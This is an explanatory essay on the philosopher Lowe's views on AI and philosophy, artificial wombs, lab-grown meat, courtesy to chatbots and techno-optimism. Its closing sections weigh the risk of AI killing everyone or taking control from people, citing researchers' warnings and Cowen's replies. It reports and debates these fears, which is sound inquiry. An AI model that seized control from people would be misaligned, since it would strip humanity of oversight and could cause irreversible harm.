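In mid-2025 Lowe made a larger claim on her Substack, that the age of AI is the age of philosophy. Two reasons for this can be inferred from her remarks elsewhere. The first is that anyone who can pay for a good model can now have a philosophical discussion, even if they don't know any philosophers. The second is that new technologies create moral questions that people must think through, so there will be more philosophy to do.

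Both reasons could be right without professional philosophers benefiting. Eric Steinhart warned in the Daily Nous thread that people interested in philosophy might turn to AI instead of professional philosophers, making the philosophers obsolete regardless of what they thought of its quality. Mathieu Rees was more worried that universities would replace academics with worse systems that administrators considered good enough. Lowe's own predictions are similar, but she looks forward to the change. People might also ask models for philosophical answers and do less philosophy themselves, which would be a poor age of philosophy by Lowe's standards.

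### When nobody can check the answer

Curtis Franks, another Daily Nous commenter, said doctoral committees often expect a student to solve an open problem. If models could solve one in a field like modal logic or complexity theory, he hoped somebody would have told the press. In mathematics, AI has since produced what A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, replying to Kaufman at Leiter Reports, called a "recent deluge" of proved results. Jimenez-Cordero said the models have largely tried one standard technique after another until something worked, though training has also given them a kind of intuition for what might work.

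Mathematicians can check a model's proof step by step. Philosophers can also check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but in ethics people mostly disagree about the premises. This makes it hard to train a model to do better or to tell whether it has improved. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers how AI might get round this problem. The blogger rates current models' philosophical answers below those of PhD students but above those of most undergraduates. This is much lower than Lowe's rating of o1 pro, although it too is one person's impression.

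Bentham's Bulldog is still fairly optimistic, giving perhaps 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans already seem to know things they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Whatever lets us know such things arose without evolution selecting us for philosophy, so it might also arise in a machine, especially if its builders were aiming for it.

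The essay's first detailed proposal relies on the fact that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would grade models on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agreed with the conclusions. The improved models would then grade the next generation, and so on. Having Lowe as an examiner would be a problem because she would grade down any consequentialist argument. A utilitarian would grade the same argument differently, and the proposal doesn't specify whose grades should count.

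The grading could also fail past some level of ability, because a model might no longer recognise philosophy better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog, though, would find it a bit surprising if the pattern stopped abruptly.

The other main proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who would train many very capable AIs to reason in different ways. Some might put more weight on intuitions and others on simplicity. Humans would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust those AIs on questions whose answers can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this could fail if moral knowledge depends on starting with the right intuitions, since an AI could be excellent at forecasting and still start from the wrong ones.

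AI may be useful to philosophers long before anyone solves this problem. Jimenez-Cordero replied to Kaufman that philosophers do accumulate results of a kind, because they learn which arguments fail and which objections each theory faces. Much of that work consists of trying one objection after another, or varying a theory slightly to see whether it does better, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at it. Lowe did something similar when she had o1 pro play Strawson and two Nozicks. She could judge the arguments it produced about catastrophic moral horror for herself, so she didn't need the model to have the right answer.

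## How Lowe weighs new technology's promise against its dangers

Lowe is interested in how people's obligations change when new things become possible. On Then Do Better, Yeoh asked her whether the best possible society would revive the woolly mammoth. She hoped it would, and added that she would probably want Jurassic Park to happen too. She also thought that if we have a duty to stop living species from dying out, we might owe something to extinct ones once scientists can bring them back. When Yeoh mentioned that mammoths could help the Siberian tundra, Lowe was a little anxious, because she didn't like the idea of reviving a creature mainly as a means to some other end.

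Later in the conversation, Lowe agreed with Kant that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. A new technology can therefore remove inability as a reason for not acting. That doesn't oblige people to use it, since a government that could revive mammoths might have better uses for the money. Lowe concludes that we should work out the ethics of a technology before it arrives. Her most detailed example is the artificial womb.

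### Artificial wombs

An artificial womb is a machine in which a fetus could develop outside anyone's body. Lowe started with her worries about surrogacy when Yeoh asked about an essay she had written on artificial wombs. She fears that surrogacy exploits women by using them as vessels, and she is uneasy about separating a baby from the person who gave birth to it. With a machine there would be no surrogate to exploit, but she didn't think this entirely removed the problem for the baby, because there are questions about what it is to be born of a machine.

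Lowe complained that people usually argue about artificial wombs from only one side, either the woman's or the fetus's. For women, giving birth is "brutal and risky", and motherhood can reduce their income and opportunities at work. For fetuses, a machine would make monitoring and treatment easier. A friend had also pointed out to her that it is unfair for fetuses to get very different starts in life depending on whether the pregnant woman smokes and drinks heavily or follows the best medical guidance. A machine would reduce this unfairness because it could give every fetus what it needs.

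But Lowe also asked how developing inside a machine would affect a fetus psychologically, which she said was very hard to know how to answer. She still expected "vast benefits" and thought the technology was highly likely to come.

Lowe thinks we will be in a much better place if we settle some basic principles before artificial wombs come into use. If doctors become able to save a fetus of eight or ten weeks, it will be hard to tell them not to, and they will start doing it. Some women will want to use artificial wombs by choice, and anyone who wants to stop them will need a good argument. One argument might be about resources, since the fact that something is possible doesn't show that taxpayers should fund it on the National Health Service. But once a practice is under way, people start to justify it because it exists, and they don't like to abandon something they have already paid for.

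Lowe is probably right about how people behave, but some of the evidence they need won't exist until the technology does. For example, nobody can yet study children who developed in machines. People who think about the technology early are therefore more likely to settle who should decide and who should pay than whether the machine is good for children.

The bioethicist Giulia Cavaliere (2019) is less confident about the benefits to women. She says that defenders of artificial wombs promise all women more equality and freedom, but that the technology would probably help only a small group, arguably not the women who most need it, and might leave existing social and working arrangements as they are. Lowe's list of benefits is open to this objection, because a woman who can't afford time off work might not be able to afford an artificial womb. But Cavaliere's objection is about who would benefit,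 and it doesn't show that using an artificial womb would be wrong.

Compulsion is a more serious problem by Lowe's own standards. In Santa Clara University's *A philosophy professor examines the ethics behind artificial womb technology*, the professor fears that a state could claim an interest in potential life and legally compel someone to have a caesarean section and place the fetus in an artificial womb. Lowe talked about women who want to opt in. But if she is right that people will start saving fetuses as soon as they can, they may also want to save the fetuses of women who refuse. Forcing those women would gravely violate freedom as Lowe understands it, which is acting of one's own accord. She would presumably reply that this is the sort of question to settle in advance.

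### Lab-grown meat and politeness to chatbots

Lowe is less welcoming to lab-grown meat. She loves cooking and eating meat but thinks doing so disrespects the animal. For a long time she expected that meat grown from cells would let her enjoy meat without doing wrong, but she changed her mind and wrote about it for the magazine Aeon.

Her argument, as she explained it to Yeoh, starts from a video game in which the aim is to beat up and abuse women. No real woman gets hurt. The game may be bad for the player, but Lowe thinks it is also disrespectful to womankind. She thinks eating a lab-grown steak is similarly disrespectful to cows in general, even though no cow has died, because the steak is meant to be as close as possible to a piece of a cow. She said this was "probably" her position, and allowed that lab-grown meat would be a little less bad than the real meat she still eats.

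The analogy isn't perfect, because players of the game enjoy pretending to hurt someone, whereas most people eating a steak enjoy the taste and aren't thinking about the cow. Her argument also seems to cover more than she may want it to. If imitating beef disrespects cows, then a convincing burger made from peas would be disrespectful too.

In *The Ethics of Producing In Vitro Meat*, the philosophers Schaefer and Savulescu consider three objections to lab-grown meat: that it disrespects animals or nature, that it would lead to fewer happy animals, and that it could lead to cannibalism. They conclude that its defenders can overcome all three. Ben Bramble is closer to Lowe, as he thinks there is something morally "off" about eating the flesh of sentient beings, however it is produced. He argues that an animal's body is intimately connected with everything good and bad in its life, and that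 anyone who truly understood this wouldn't want to eat flesh. This reason has the advantage of not counting against pea burgers. Bramble wants a public reckoning with factory farming instead of a switch to lab-grown meat.

A chatbot is also an imitation, and Lowe has mixed feelings about mistreating one. In her philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, she ended up bullying it while trying to find out whether it was a consequentialist. She told Yeoh that she felt "morally dirty" afterwards, although she thought it probably had no moral status, meaning it doesn't matter morally for its own sake. She wasn't sure that anyone could be awful to it, any more than to a wall. But she thinks people have obligations to themselves, including to become as good as they can, so they should practise good behaviour. She thanks the model, and suspects that it responds better to polite users, which she thinks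 is probably a good thing to build in.

This can't be the whole explanation, because hardly anyone feels dirty after shouting at a wall. Presumably a chatbot is different because it replies like a person, so someone who is cruel to it is practising cruelty to people. Her argument about the video game would give her another reason, though she didn't use it here. If abusing an imitation woman disrespects women, then bullying an imitation person might disrespect people.

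Both reasons hold even if the model feels nothing, but her comparison with a wall makes that seem more certain than it is. A post at Marginal Revolution about whether Homer's Achilles was conscious points out that we have no good test for consciousness in ancient people, other animals or machines. It also notes that doubts about whether babies could feel pain once helped to justify operating on them without anaesthetic. If a model has moral status, a user who bullies it wrongs the model as well as failing in a duty to herself.

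### What kind of optimist she is

Lowe doesn't favour every new technology. She welcomes a machine that could replace pregnancy, but objects to a steak that could replace the slaughter of animals. Whether she counts as a technological optimist depends on what the term means. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines optimism as the view that good prevails over bad. Expecting things to improve isn't enough. If life is mostly bad and the only change is that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week, the future will be slightly better but still give no reason for optimism. Techno-optimists add that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail. They may mean in the present or in the future, and they may think that good will certainly prevail or only that it could.

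Danaher says a techno-optimist has to defend four premises. The facts premise is a claim about what the world is or will be like, and the values premise is a claim about what counts as good and bad. The evaluation premise is that, when those values are applied to the facts, the good outweighs the bad. The technology premise is that technology is a key reason for this.

He then considers five critiques. The values critique is that optimists measure the world by the wrong goods, or can't measure it reliably. The treadmill critique is that people get used to each improvement and are soon no more satisfied than before. The sustainability critique is that the gains can't last, for example because the environment won't support them. Critics also argue that techno-optimism is irrational, a matter of faith with little evidence behind it, and that technology is insufficient, because it does little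 good without suitable institutions and choices.

The values critique is the most awkward one for Lowe. Danaher admits that it is very difficult to tell whether good has overtaken bad, and Lowe, who is deeply sceptical about putting values on lives, would find the comparison harder than most. But she hasn't claimed that good will overtake bad. When Yeoh asked which of today's practices people would condemn in a century or two, she said she couldn't predict what those people would be capable of knowing, and that they might be "far more stupid" or living in silos after a nuclear war.

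Danaher concludes that strong techno-optimism isn't defensible, but that a modest version based on human agency may be. If good can prevail and people can help bring that about, then perhaps they should be optimistic, because optimism will encourage them to do the work. This version assumes that people will still be around and in charge. Lowe's advice about artificial wombs fits it fairly well, since she expects large benefits but wants people to deliberate before habit takes over. This is an inference from her comments on one technology, and she doesn't describe herself in Danaher's terms.

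### Catastrophic AI risk

Lowe doesn't appear to have said publicly whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction or take control from people, or whether governments should regulate or pause it. When Yeoh asked if her thinking about artificial wombs carried over to AI soldiers, she answered only about wombs. Any claim below about what she would or could say is therefore an inference from her general premises.

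If building an AI system carries a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. Some people in the industry think the danger is far greater. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. The same calculation would give more than 800 million expected deaths.

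A consequentialist may weigh these deaths against the lives that AI could save. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so the expected deaths from a 1 per cent risk would be offset if the system prevented about sixteen months' worth of deaths. But that counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and anyone who agrees with Cowen that distant gains and losses matter about as much as present ones should consider the loss enormously larger. So consequentialists can want to race ahead or stop completely, depending on the numbers they use.

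Lowe couldn't settle the matter by adding up expected benefits and harms, whatever the total. Even a gamble with a good expected value may be one that nobody has the right to impose on others. Most of the world's 8 billion people have no say in what a few AI companies build, and treating them with equal moral respect seems to require more than including them in a total.

But risk is also a problem for rights-based views, as Nozick recognised in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If even a small chance of killing someone violates their rights, nobody may drive to work or fly a plane over a town, since either could kill a stranger who never agreed to the risk. If some risks are small enough to be permissible, we need to know how small, and it's hard to derive a figure from the idea of a right.

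Nozick's own answer relied heavily on compensation. People may take some risks if they compensate those they harm. When society bans a risky activity, it should compensate the people the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who may not drive. Compensation is some help with the risks of cars, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

Lowe's remarks about insects hint at how she might approach the problem. She finds it morally repulsive to enjoy killing a spider, but she doesn't think people have to carry a little brush to avoid treading on anything. She objects to "voluntary intentional destruction". If intention were all that mattered, AI companies would bear little blame for deaths they didn't intend, but neither would drunk drivers. Lowe would therefore need to account for recklessness, and the size and probability of the harm would then matter again.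 That needn't make her a consequentialist, since she could use them to work out what respect for other people requires, much as she accepts that hospitals must calculate what their treatments cost.

Lowe's view that prison can sometimes be justified as defence rather than punishment may be more useful here. By analogy, a government might stop a company from training a dangerous model without accusing it of a crime. But defence is justified only if the threat is serious enough, and informed people disagree about how serious the threat from AI is.

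Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that its developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade ends. Hubinger agreed. These fears are a reason to take the threat seriously, but they don't show how large it is.

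Cowen is sceptical of a broader fear, that AI will take away people's control or agency. Writing at Marginal Revolution, he calls such critiques "long on emotion and short on social science" and complains that they rarely compare the power people would lose with the power they would gain. He asked GPT whether anyone had made the comparison in detail. It found little, but its reply included further remarks, to which Cowen responded "Amen". According to these remarks, people often lack power now because they depend on others with scarce cognitive abilities, which AI could supply. Another remark was a question about why so many scenarios have AI improving while people's tools for monitoring and directing it stay much the same. The strongest counterargument, according to GPT's reply, was that the gains might be temporary and the eventual loss irreversible, which needed explicit modelling.

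In another post, Cowen imagines twenty important mathematical problems. With AI, machines solve seventeen and humans solve one. If we ban or limit AI, humans eventually solve three. He thinks people have less power in the world where only three problems get solved, and compares taking pride in the two extra human proofs to protectionism.

Lowe might disagree with how he measures power. Her account of freedom depends on whether people deliberate, choose and act, which the number of solved problems doesn't measure. But she would also have a reason to side with him, because a ban would stop mathematicians from using a tool they had freely chosen.

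Cowen's example doesn't answer Christiano, though, because it assumes that people remain in charge of the machines, and in a takeover they wouldn't. Lowe's own argument for settling the ethics early was about practices that people could reverse but probably won't once they are used to them. After a takeover, people might badly want to go back but be unable to.
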